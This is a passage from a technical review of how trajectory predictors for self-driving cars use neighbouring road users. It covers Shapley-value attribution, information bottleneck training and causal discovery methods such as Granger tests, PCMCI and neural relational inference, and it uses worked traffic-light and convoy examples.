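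The same difficulty arises with simulated cars. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, consider a self-driving car that has to wait for two approaching vehicles before turning left at a T-junction. Removing either vehicle leaves the other in the way, so both seem irrelevant. They instead start from an empty road, add one vehicle at a time, and measure how far the path planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system, moves from its empty-road path. Each of the two vehicles now counts as relevant. Each of the two pedestrians in the lane would too, with an effect of 7 metres.

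Adding agents one at a time has the opposite weakness. It identifies agents that would change the plan on their own, so it misses a cyclist who affects the plan only because a bus is also there. It can also count a vehicle that made no difference in the actual scene because another was already blocking the way.

Lusvarghi and colleagues also used the junction to check human judgement. A vehicle turning left towards the self-driving car's route changed the planned path by an average of 6.1 metres. A vehicle that stopped to give way did not change it, yet human labellers marked such a vehicle as relevant in an earlier dataset. The researchers treat this as a labelling error, but it may equally reflect a difference between drivers, since a person might slow down in case the other car pulls out, and the CausalAgents instructions explicitly include agents that matter because of what they might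 do.

Two other projects use CARLA, the driving simulator from the imitation experiments. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn and records how the driving of PlanT 2.0, a Transformer-based planner, changes. It uses these measured causal effects to check whether the planner's attention weights indicate which objects affect its driving. Removing one object at a time would again miss two cars that block the same turn. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) runs the same short scene three times, varying only the self-driving car's action and whether an event occurs, such as a vehicle emerging from a side street. The resulting videos provide the ground truth for testing models that generate future camera images. Both vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the other driver never reacts to what the self-driving car does.

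These vehicle tests cover planners and video models. Repeating the pedestrian experiment for trajectory predictors in traffic would require simulated drivers who react to one another and obey the same traffic lights, so that one car's motion could help predict another's without influencing it.

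## Measuring each agent's contribution and compressing agent information

Removing agents one at a time from a full scene can miss joint effects, and so can adding them one at a time to an empty road. The Shapley value, developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members, avoids this problem by averaging an agent's effect over every possible set of other agents. Jost and colleagues used it to measure how much each surrounding agent improves or worsens a forecast. They then tried to make predictors more selective by limiting how much information about surrounding agents reaches the forecast.

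### Dividing the error among the neighbours

Suppose a predictor's error is 1.10 metres with no neighbours in the input, 0.90 with only neighbour A, 1.15 with only neighbour B, and 1.00 with both. The neighbours can be added to the input in two orders.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20 | 1.00 − 0.90 = +0.10 |
| B, then A | 1.00 − 1.15 = −0.15 | 1.15 − 1.10 = +0.05 |
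| Average | −0.175 | +0.075 |

The averages are the Shapley values. A is helpful because it lowers the error, and B is harmful because it raises the error. The two values add up to −0.10, which is the error with both neighbours minus the error with neither.

For a set *N* of neighbours, the Shapley value of neighbour *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

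Here *v*(*S*) is the error when the model receives only the neighbours in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those neighbours come before *i*. With two neighbours, the fraction is always one half.

The formula works for the two pedestrians standing side by side in front of a car. A good predictor's error is 0 metres if its input contains either pedestrian or both, and 7 metres if it contains neither. Removing only one pedestrian doesn't change the error, but each has a Shapley value of −3.5 metres, half of the 7-metre reduction they produce together.

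Calculating each neighbour's contribution exactly requires a forecast for every subset of neighbours, or about 16.8 million for 24 neighbours. Jost and colleagues therefore approximated it by averaging over a random sample of orderings of the neighbours. With 24 neighbours, a hundred orderings require about 2,400 forecasts.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can have a non-zero Shapley value, while a relevant one can have a value of zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning. Dividing up a forecast's error is arguably such a setting, because the values add up to a measurable change. But many of the agent subsets used to compute them are nearly empty scenes, which a predictor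 may handle badly because they were rare in its training data.

### An early finding that neighbours hardly matter

Researchers had doubted for some time that predictors make good use of neighbours. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) reports that two neural networks did worst when given the past paths of a pedestrian's 12 closest neighbours. In *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied Shapley values to the errors of trajectory predictors. For each scene they took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these contributions over the dataset.

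The neighbours' average contribution was close to zero on nuScenes and on two sets of mostly pedestrian recordings. A random agent inserted into the scene contributed about as much as the real neighbours. On nuScenes, the minADE of Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, was 0.49 metres with or without neighbours. However, the models could learn to use neighbours when doing so improved their predictions. On recordings of NBA basketball games, removing all the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s minADE from 4.86 to 6.62.

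Makansi and colleagues note that a neighbour's usefulness for prediction is evidence of causal influence only if, among other conditions, no unobserved common cause affects both road users. Car R at the traffic light fails this condition because the light affects both R and Y.

### Helpful and harmful agents in newer predictors

Jost and colleagues tested five more recent predictors. QEANet and LAformer forecast one target at a time on nuScenes, MTR and EDA do the same on Waymo's data, and BeTop jointly forecasts two interacting Waymo agents. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds, except BeTop, which they trained with three. The seed determines a model's initial weights and other chance elements of training.

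They classified agents by their effect on negative log-likelihood, which accounts for the probabilities of all candidate paths. They call helpful agents "Super Agents" and harmful ones "Confounding Agents". The second name is misleading, since a harmful agent need not be a confounder in the sense of a common cause.

Their insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. In the example with A and B, the error would fall from 1.10 to 0.90 metres and then rise to 1.00. QEANet's error followed the same U-shape, because a few agents improved the forecast and many others then made it worse. The rise was much larger on validation scenes than on training scenes, which Jost and colleagues take as a hint that the model had overfitted to irrelevant details.

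The table gives each model's minADE in metres with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The last column gives the share of the helpful neighbours' benefit that the harmful ones cancel. For QEANet, the helpful neighbours lower the error by 0.155 metres and the harmful ones raise it by 0.092 metres, cancelling 59% of the benefit.

| Model | Dataset | All | Only helpful | None | Benefit lost |
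|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 46% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 3% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 3% |
| BeTop | Waymo, joint | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 25% |

Jost and colleagues write that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out. This fairly describes the nuScenes models on negative log-likelihood, where the harmful agents undo 67% of the benefit for QEANet and 75% for LAformer. On minADE the contributions cancel only partly, and the harmful agents hardly affect MTR and EDA. For MTR they make a difference of 0.005 metres, far less than the standard deviation of 0.026 between its training runs. Neighbours also clearly help all five models overall, whereas Makansi and colleagues found that they did not help earlier models.

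The difference between the datasets has several possible explanations. nuScenes is much smaller, so models trained on it are more likely to learn chance patterns. Bystanders may also do more harm in crowded scenes, and the figures for MTR and EDA exclude scenes with more than 24 agents because these would have taken too much computing time. Harmful agents could distort the probabilities that MTR assigns to its paths without affecting minADE. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BeTop trained on the full Waymo dataset, while MTR and EDA trained on a fifth of it.

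### Choosing agents in hindsight

The scores with only helpful agents depend on information that no predictor has when it makes a forecast, so they don't show what a better model could achieve. Jost and colleagues identify the helpful agents by comparing forecasts with the path the target actually took, which they state is possible only afterwards. Even if neighbours added only random noise to a forecast, some would happen to move it closer to the true path, and keeping only those would lower the error.

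The traffic light example shows how large this effect can be, even for an ideal model, which has the lowest average loss possible with its inputs. When the light reading is right 80% of the time, R helps the forecast if Y does the same as R and harms it otherwise. The two cars act differently in 9.5% of scenes, so R is a harmful agent in all of those.

Using R in every scene gives an average loss of 0.30. Leaving R out only in the scenes where it turns out to be harmful lowers the loss to 0.17. Even a model that knew the true state of the light could not get below 0.20, so deciding in hindsight when to use R can give a score that no real forecast could match.

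An experiment with pedestrians shows the same gap between choosing whom to ignore in hindsight and choosing in advance. In *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction*, Urano, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025) masked the people around a pedestrian one at a time and kept the forecast closest to the true path in each scene. This lowered the average error from 0.376 to 0.314. They also trained a small network to select neighbours in advance, but its selections gave an error of 0.377, slightly worse than including everyone.

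This doesn't rule out selection in advance. Urano and colleagues designed their network mainly for speed, and it reduced computation by 8.1% on average. Its training also rewarded large differences between people's importance scores, which they believe conflicts with accuracy. But the 16% improvement from selection in hindsight doesn't indicate how much a practical selector could gain.

### Models that disagree about who helps

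If helpfulness reflected something stable about a scene, the same agents should help every model with the same design and training data. Jost and colleagues tested this with QEANet on nuScenes. For each agent, they counted how many of five models had a Shapley value below zero for it. A count of five means the agent was helpful in all five models, and a count of zero means it was harmful in all five.

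The five models, trained with different seeds, agreed about as often as random guesses would. If each model's answer were a fair coin toss, all five would agree on only one agent in 16. A single model run five times with different random draws gave mostly consistent results, so the disagreement comes from training rather than from randomness in the forecasts.

A shared traffic light creates a link in the data that all five models learned from, so they should all learn it and agree that R is helpful when the cars move together. Their near-random agreement suggests that the dependence is more likely to come from chance patterns, or from details that the training data don't determine and each model learns differently. Links from common causes may still explain why the models agree on some agents.

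However, the count uses only the sign of the Shapley value, so a parked car that barely changes the loss counts as much as a car that determines the whole forecast. An agent with such a small effect can easily be helpful for one model and harmful for another. If most agents in a scene have little effect, agreement could be low overall even if the models agreed on the few that matter most.

Similar disagreement occurs outside driving. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) compared models that differed only in their random seed or in one training example. On a credit-risk dataset, pairs of models with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. The paper also proves that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input but respond completely differently to small changes in almost every input.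 Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which inputs a model depends on.

Combining several models roughly doubled their agreement on the main measures of feature importance. Averaging trajectory predictors trained with different seeds might make their dependence on neighbours more stable too, but it would not remove a dependence they all share.

### Comparison with human labels

Jost and colleagues had hoped that the helpful agents would be the causal ones, so that Shapley values could guide training without expensive human labels. They tested this for MTR using the labels from CausalAgents. Causal agents were helpful only slightly more often than chance, and many of them made the forecast worse. For non-causal agents, the counts matched the random baseline.

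They conclude that the model does not prioritise causally relevant agents, but their deletion test supports a more moderate conclusion. Deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error about five times as much as deleting the non-causal ones, although there are far fewer causal agents. MTR therefore depends far more on causal agents than on others, but that dependence often doesn't bring its forecast closer to the recorded path.

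Perfect alignment would be surprising. Some agents labelled causal had no effect on the recorded path. A causal agent can also make the prediction worse if the model overreacts to it, for example by forecasting a full stop when the driver only slows down, and a non-causal agent such as R can make the prediction better.

### Penalising information about neighbours

To make predictors more selective, Jost and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck, a training method that makes a network pay for the information it passes on. If *X* is the input, *Y* the outcome to be predicted and *T* a compressed version of *X*, training minimises

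$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}}=-I(Y;T)+\beta\,I(X;T)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards keeping information that predicts the outcome. The second penalises keeping information about the input, and *β* sets the strength of that penalty.

Neither term is easy to compute in a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that training can handle. Their network turns each input into a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for every number in *T*, then passes on a random draw. The ordinary prediction loss takes the place of the first term. For the second, they measure how far the distribution of each number is from a standard bell curve:

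$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

If *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1 for every input, the draw is pure noise and the penalty is zero. If *μ* is 2 and *σ* is 0.5, the draw carries much more information about the input and the penalty is 2.32. The network can therefore reduce its loss by adding noise to whatever doesn't help the prediction.

This lowered the error rate on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits from 1.38% to 1.13%. The error rose steeply when *β* was so high that the information getting through fell below about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

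The value of information about a neighbour depends on what the target is doing. A car waiting on a side road matters more to a target that is about to cross its path than to one driving away. Jost and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of the bottleneck:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}=-I(Y;T\mid C)+\beta\,I(N;T\mid C)$$

*Y* is the target's future path, *C* (for context) is its past motion, *N* is the information about its neighbours, and *T* is the compressed version of *N*. The first term now rewards only what the neighbours reveal beyond the target's own motion. The second penalises only information about the neighbours that the target's motion doesn't already provide.

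Suppose one bit encodes whether the car ahead is braking and provides 0.3 bits of information about the target's future. Another bit encodes the direction a parked car is facing and provides 0.01 bits. With *β* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per bit, so the model should keep the first and discard the second.

The conditional objective comes from *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning* (Lee, Hyun and colleagues, 2023), which predicts how pairs of molecules interact. The parts of a molecule worth keeping depend on its partner. For example, a certain group of atoms makes a molecule less soluble in water but may not matter in oil. The network learns a probability for each atom and uses it to decide at random whether to replace the atom's features with noise. In the paper's tests, *β* = 1 always gave the worst results because it removed too much information, but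 smaller values weren't always better the lower they went. With no penalty (*β* = 0), training doesn't push the model to find the important part of the molecule.

Jost and colleagues insert the bottleneck into trajectory predictors after the encoder, before the tokens of different agents mix. The bottleneck takes the target's token as context and needs no human labels. They chose *β* for each model by trying values between 0.01 and 100. Ahmadi and colleagues also build a bottleneck into their predictor, but they create it with a sparse causal graph.

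### Mixed results

The bottleneck made three of the five models slightly more accurate and two less accurate. These minADE values for MTR and EDA come from Waymo's validation data without the limit of 24 agents, so they differ from those in the earlier table.

| Model | minADE without bottleneck (m) | minADE with bottleneck (m) |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 |
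| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

QEANet's gain is about as large as the variation between its training runs. Its error without any neighbours also fell, from 1.116 to 1.109 metres, so better use of neighbours can't explain most of the improvement. Jost and colleagues make the same point and attribute the gain to a generally more robust model. BeTop got worse on every reported measure, and its miss rate rose from 29.8% to 31.8%.

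Harmful agents did less damage in some models. For QEANet, the gap between using all neighbours and using only the helpful ones narrowed from 0.092 to 0.065 metres, partly because the forecasts with only helpful agents became worse. For MTR, the gap fell from 0.005 metres to zero. Jost and colleagues also report that neighbours became more useful to both MTR and EDA, but in their figures the benefit of including all neighbours rose for EDA, from 0.168 to 0.171 metres, and fell for MTR, from 0.193 to 0.172 metres.

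The deletion test gives a similar picture. The table shows deletion sensitivity as a share of the original minADE.

| Model | Non-causal agents deleted | Causal agents deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6% | 58.1% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% | 4.3 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8% | 65.6% | 4.4 |

The researchers wanted to reduce sensitivity to non-causal agents, and for EDA the reduction is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. But sensitivity to causal agents also fell, and the ratio between the two hardly changed. The bottleneck seems to have weakened the models' dependence on neighbours in general. Jost and colleagues count both reductions as gains in robustness. But a forecast should change when a causal agent disappears, and Rahimi and colleagues' simulated scenes suggest that predictors already react too weakly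 to such agents.

LAformer is the clearest example of a model becoming more stable but benefiting less from neighbours. When Jost and colleagues added random noise to the input tracks, the bottleneck cut LAformer's sensitivity by about two thirds, from 1.06% to 0.35% at the lower noise level and from 2.06% to 0.71% at the higher one. But it also reduced the benefit of including neighbours from 0.076 to 0.047 metres. On negative log-likelihood, LAformer with the bottleneck did better with no neighbours (34.0) than with all of them (35.7). The bottleneck changed QEANet's sensitivity to noise only slightly, from 0.75% to 0.72% at the lower level and from 1.48% to 1.33% at the higher one.

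The bottleneck did not make MTR better at identifying causal agents. Models trained with different seeds still disagreed, no more causal agents were helpful than before, and the counts for non-causal agents still matched the random baseline. The only encouraging change was among the causal agents that helped all five models, whose average Shapley value went from about −0.5 to about −3, meaning they improved the forecasts much more than before. However, these may not be the same agents with and without the bottleneck.

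Compression doesn't single out causes because the objective rewards information that predicts the target's path, whether or not the neighbour influences that path. At the traffic light, R's movement lowers the average loss for Y by 0.24 and contains 0.54 units of information beyond the model's reading of the light. If that reading is part of the context, keeping R's movement gives a better value of the objective than discarding it for any *β* below about 0.45. A stronger penalty could remove R, but it could also remove a causal agent whose motion predicts less about Y for the same amount of information.

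## Recovering causal links from recorded traffic

Causal discovery tries to separate road users that influence the target from those that only move like it, which an information bottleneck can't do. It infers from data a causal graph whose arrows show which agent influences which. Most applications are in fields such as medicine and economics, where researchers have large datasets and time to analyse them. A predictor in a self-driving car, however, often has about a second of data on each neighbour's motion.

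### Granger causality

One of the most common methods goes back to the economist Clive Granger, who proposed in 1969 to test whether the past of one time series improves the forecast of another. For the speeds *x* and *y* of two cars, the test fits two regressions:

$$y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}a_k\,y_{t-k}+\varepsilon_t \qquad\qquad y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}\left(a_k\,y_{t-k}+b_k\,x_{t-k}\right)+\varepsilon_t$$

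The first forecasts car Y's speed from its own last *τ* values, and the second adds the last *τ* values of car X. An F-test then compares their sums of squared errors, RSS₁ and RSS₂, over *n* forecasts:

$$F=\frac{(\text{RSS}_1-\text{RSS}_2)/\tau}{\text{RSS}_2/(n-2\tau)}$$

If *F* is too large to be a matter of chance, X "Granger-causes" Y.

Testing cars in pairs produces false links in a queue. If A brakes, then B behind it, then C behind B, A's past helps to forecast C, so the test adds a direct link from A to C even though A affects C only through B. The multivariate version includes all the other cars in both regressions, so it links A to C only if A's past improves the forecast beyond what B's past provides.

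According to *Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020), the links found by a Granger test match the true causal links when the data include all relevant variables and no influence acts within a single time step. If relevant variables are missing, the test measures much the same thing as a predictor's training loss, which is whether a neighbour's past lowers the forecast error.

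### One light and two reaction times

Suppose cars R and Y respond to the same light, which is missing from the recording. R's driver reacts after half a second and Y's driver after a full second. With time steps of half a second, their accelerations are

$$r_t=u_{t-1}+e_t \qquad\qquad y_t=u_{t-2}+e'_t$$

Here *u* is the signal, and *e* and *e′* are the drivers' individual variations, each with a variance of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, *u* takes a new random value with a variance of 1 at every step, although a real light changes far less often.

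| Inputs to the forecast of Y | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| Y's past | 1.25 |
| Y's past and R's past | 0.45 |
| Y's past and the signal's past | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.25 |

Over 100 steps, *F* is about 174, far above the 3.9 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. Y's past does not improve the forecast of R, so the test returns a single arrow from R to Y. Yet R has no influence on Y. If Y's driver had been quicker than R's, the arrow would point the other way.

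Recording the light solves the problem. Once both regressions include the signal, R's past adds nothing and the arrow disappears.

### Testing for independence

Constraint-based methods start from the pattern of dependence among all the variables. The oldest in wide use is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or when some of their neighbours are held fixed.

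Suppose the correlation in the queue is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 between A and C. The partial correlation of A and C given B is proportional to 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, which is zero, so PC removes the link between A and C.

The direction of influence is harder to find. The same correlations would arise if B influenced both A and C, or if influence ran from C to A. PC can orient some arrows where two independent variables become dependent once a third is held fixed, which happens when both influence the third, but it leaves the other arrows undirected. In recordings, time order helps, since a later movement can't cause an earlier one.

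PCMCI adapts the PC algorithm to time series. A car's speed changes little from one moment to the next, and two series that vary this smoothly can look related by chance. PCMCI therefore tests each pair while holding fixed the apparent causes of both, including their own past values.

None of this removes the false arrow from R to Y at the light. R's acceleration has a correlation of 0.8 with Y's acceleration half a second later. Controlling for other cars leaves some of that correlation unless the signal can be fully inferred from them, while controlling for the light would bring it to zero. The tsFCI method allows for hidden common causes and can mark a link as possibly due to one, but it needs more evidence from other variables to do so. With only R and Y in the data, it could not tell whether R influences Y or a hidden cause influences both.

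### How traffic breaks the assumptions

A traffic light whose state is not recorded violates the assumption that the data include every common cause. This is an ordinary problem, since Yan and colleagues found that most signal states in Waymo's data were missing or unknown. Brake lights, indicators and pedestrians hidden from the sensors can also violate the assumption.

Constraint-based methods also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph implies it. When a bus slows down, the driver behind may slow down too, or change lanes and speed up to overtake. If the two responses balance out, the speeds of the bus and the car are uncorrelated, and a correlation test misses the link even though the bus affects the car every time. Exact dependence between variables can also lead to errors. In de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar example, a standard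 test would have rejected the true causes.

Most methods also assume that the links stay the same throughout the recording. But Y follows R only until one of them turns off the road, and a driver looking in the mirror reacts later than one watching the road. A regression with one fixed set of delays averages over these changes.

Short recordings may also contain too little data to identify causal links. A ten-second scene at ten readings a second has 100 readings per car. A regression that looks back 2.5 seconds can forecast only the last 75 of them, and with three cars it has 75 coefficients to estimate, enough to fit the data perfectly whatever the cars did. Given only one second of history, it could not make any forecasts, because it needs 2.5 seconds of readings. Long recordings may also be inadequate. If two cars hold a steady speed and distance for a minute, the recording provides little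 evidence of how one would react to the other.

### Ten methods on a convoy

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used about the simplest scene possible, in which one car follows another and a third car elsewhere is independent of both. The rear car responds when the front car speeds up or slows down, so of the six possible causal links among the three cars, only the one from the front car to the rear car is correct.

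They found 50 such scenes by hand in Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto and extracted 3,395 automatically from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They generated another 200 synthetic scenes, half for tests on speed and half for tests on acceleration. Each synthetic scene lasts 50 to 70 seconds and contains 12 interactions, and the rear driver always reacts after exactly half a second. The real scenes mostly last 30 seconds or less and contain a few interactions at most.

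The score is F1, which combines missed and false arrows:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

TP is the number of correct arrows found, FP the number of false ones and FN the number missed. A method that finds the correct arrow scores 1 if it adds no false ones, 0.67 with one false arrow and 0.5 with two. A method that misses it scores 0. Tossing a coin for each arrow would average about 0.24.

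On synthetic scenes, multivariate Granger causality and TiMINo scored close to 1. TiMINo checks whether a regression's errors are independent of its inputs. On real scenes, the best score was about 0.565, from DYNOTEARS, which fits one linear model to all the cars and keeps the links with large weights. PCMCI was competitive, but at least one other method beat it in every comparison. Pairwise Granger causality and tsFCI did worse, and two methods failed almost completely.

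These scores are best cases, because Howard and Kunze report each method with the settings that worked best on each dataset. They attribute the drop from synthetic to real scenes to sensor noise, changing reaction times and the scarcity of interactions. CD-NOD, which is designed to exploit links that change over time, also did poorly, perhaps because short scenes provide so little data. Running time can also be an obstacle, as a version of PCMCI with a more flexible independence test took almost half an hour per run.

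The ground-truth causal links are partly assumed. On highD, the third car comes from another lane and is therefore assumed to be independent of the other two, but a jam ahead can slow both lanes. A causal link to or from that car would still be wrong in such a scene, and the jam is a common cause that could lead a discovery method to infer one. The two cars in the convoy could also both be slowing for traffic ahead, which the three-car data leave out.

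### Re-simulating a scene without one decision

In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) avoid the need for many repeated interactions by looking at individual decisions and using a simulator to work out what would have happened without them. The simulator's rules have to stand in for real drivers, unlike in Rahimi and colleagues' simulated scenes.

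The method first extracts decisions from each car's track. A decision begins when acceleration or braking passes 0.2 metres per second squared, and it counts if it lasts at least a second and changes the speed by at least 1 metre per second. Each decision has a target speed and a time by which the car reaches it.

The simulator runs the scene four times for each pair of an earlier decision by one car and a later decision by another. For example, the front car might brake and the rear car brake after it, or the front car might speed up and the rear car do the same.

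| Decisions kept | Both cars brake | Both cars speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | None |
| Front car's only | Collision | None |
| Rear car's only | None | Collision |
| Neither | None | None |

The method draws a causal link when the front car's decision forced the rear car to brake or allowed it to speed up. It draws no link if the rear car would have had to brake to avoid a crash whatever the front car did, because the front car's decision is then not the reason it braked.

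This is the agency variant, which tests only for collisions. The reward variant scores each moment on speed, time to collision and the absence of a crash, then checks whether the later decision scored well only because of the earlier one. A hybrid adds links from the reward variant unless the collision test rules them out.

On 3,396 highD scenes, the best F1 scores were 0.649 for the agency variant, 0.643 for the hybrid and 0.514 for the reward variant. All three beat multivariate Granger causality and TiMINo, and Howard and Kunze report that the agency and hybrid variants scored 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS. The hybrid did best with the reward threshold at its strictest, so the reward score mostly hurt its performance. The method averaged 3.16 seconds per scene, compared with 0.407 for DYNOTEARS, 3.68 for TiMINo and 6.63 for multivariate Granger causality.

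The approach has an advantage at the traffic light because it does not need the light to be recorded. If R and Y pull away in adjacent lanes, removing R's decision causes no collision in any of the four runs, so the method correctly draws no link between them.

The method gets this result by making assumptions about drivers, which limit what it can find. The simulated driver picks a speed and reaches it at a steady rate, and in the agency variant its only goal is to avoid crashing. A driver who slows down in case a waiting car pulls out, or to let it in, would appear to the method to be acting without a cause. A convoy on a straight road suits the method well, because the main reason to react to the car in front is to avoid hitting it. The method also needs the later decision as an input, which a predictor doesn't have because that decision is what it has to forecast. Howard and Kunze see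 the current use as analysing scenes afterwards, for example after an accident.

A follow-up, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025), replaces the fixed reward with one inferred for each driver. The method simulates the actions a driver could have taken and fits weights for goals such as speed, distance and changing lanes, so that actions with outcomes close to the real one score highest. It then plans that driver's best action twice, once in the scene as it was and once with the other car continuing as before. If the two plans differ enough, the method records a causal link.

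On 115 highD scenes, this method reached an F1 of 0.768. It was far more precise than the old reward variant, although the old agency variant still scored higher. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2023, because the new study ignores the direction of links. Howard and colleagues reason that a tailgating car can influence the one in front, a link the earlier answer key counted as an error. In one scene where the road forks, the method found a link that probably exists, but for a bad reason, since the simulated driver veered off the road in both versions. They also note that if the list of goals omits a driver's actual goal, the other goals act as substitutes for it.

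### One network that infers a graph for every scene

The regression methods above fit a new model to each scene. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, a 2023 survey, contrasts them with amortised methods, which train one model on many cases with different causal graphs. This approach suits traffic, where who influences whom changes from scene to scene but the way drivers react stays roughly the same.

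Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, introduced the design that later work builds on. An encoder network takes the tracks of all the objects in a scene and gives, for each ordered pair, the probabilities of several types of link, one of which can be "no link". A decoder network then predicts each object's next position from its current state and from messages that travel only along the inferred links. The same two networks serve all scenes. Nobody tells the encoder which links are correct. It learns from the decoder's errors, through the loss

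$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j,t}\frac{\lVert x_j^t-\mu_j^t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true positions *x* and the predicted positions *μ*, scaled by a fixed variance *σ*². The second measures how far the inferred links *z* differ from a prior *p*(*z*), which can favour graphs with few links.

Objects barely affect one another within a single step, so a decoder could ignore the links between them and still predict the next step almost as accurately. Kipf and colleagues therefore make the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that the errors from ignoring the links build up.

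The networks were trained on 50,000 simulated examples of each of three physical systems. The table shows the percentage of link types that the encoder identified correctly. Guessing would get 50% right.

| System | Best correlation method, 5 objects | Encoder, 5 objects | Encoder, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles joined by springs | 52.7% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Charged particles | 55.8% | 82.1% | 70.8% |
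| Coupled oscillators | 62.8% | 96.0% | 75.7% |

Accurate forecasts are weak evidence that an inferred graph is right. For charged particles, a decoder using the inferred links had a one-step prediction error within about 1% of that of a decoder given the true links, although nearly a fifth of the inferred links were wrong. The wrong links were mostly between distant particles, which hardly affect each other. On recordings of basketball players, where nobody knows the true links, a model using the inferred graph predicted about as well as one that linked every player to every other.

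Löwe and colleagues turned this design into a method for causal discovery. They prove that if a "no link" passes on no information, the decoder's forecast for one object can depend on another only where the encoder has drawn a link, so the links are Granger-causal for the decoder. They measure accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a true link above an absent one. On coupled oscillators, their method scored 0.952, compared with 0.647 for the best of six earlier methods. When it used the learned dynamics to search for the best links in each test case, it outperformed them with fewer than 50 training examples. On simulated brain scans that all shared one graph, where amortisation can't help, it scored 0.688, below the 0.728 of a simple mutual-information measure. Ahmadi and colleagues' trajectory predictor, CRiTIC, builds on this method.

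### What prediction error can identify

Training on prediction error has the same weakness as Granger's test. In the example of the unrecorded light, a link from R to Y cuts the squared error from 1.25 to 0.45. With *σ*² set to 1, this lowers the first term of the loss by 0.4 per step, or by 8 over ten seconds. In one experiment, Kipf and colleagues set the prior probability at 0.91 for no link and 0.03 for each other type, so a link adds ln(0.91 / 0.03), or about 3.4, to the loss. The false link therefore lowers the total loss. A true link that lowered the first term by only 0.1 per step, or 2 over ten seconds, would raise the total, and training would tend to remove it. More scenes with a shared light would not remove the false link.

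Löwe and colleagues, who used only simulated data, acknowledge that a hidden common cause can produce false links, and they tried adding an estimate of the hidden variable to the encoder's output. When one particle was hidden, the model with this estimate was almost as accurate as a model that could observe every particle, while models without it got much worse as the hidden particle influenced more of the others. In a second test, a hidden temperature changed the strength of all the forces. The estimate helped again, but in that test the researchers gave the decoder the true laws of motion. They say the estimate may not identify the hidden cause and that the links may still be wrong.

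Kipf and colleagues train their model as if links stay fixed, but they note that links in traffic change over time. They suggest inferring the graph again at each time step after training, which worked well on recordings of a person walking.

### Tests with hidden common causes

McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021) built *CausalCity*, a driving simulator with traffic lights, to study causal discovery. They tested neural relational inference and a similar method on scenes with 4, 8 or 12 cars. Overall, both methods recovered causal links less well than in a toy version without lights, where cars moved at constant speed. The task was harder with more cars or a smaller share of linked cars.

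However, the simulator's definition of a link is questionable. A "leader" and its "follower" receive the same list of turns, and the leader starts ahead. Deleting the leader would not change the follower's route, because the shared list determines it. Many of these links therefore come from a common cause. Any two cars can also make each other brake, but McDuff and colleagues do not count that as a link. A method could therefore score well on this test by mistaking a common cause for a causal link between cars, which is the error a trajectory predictor needs to avoid.

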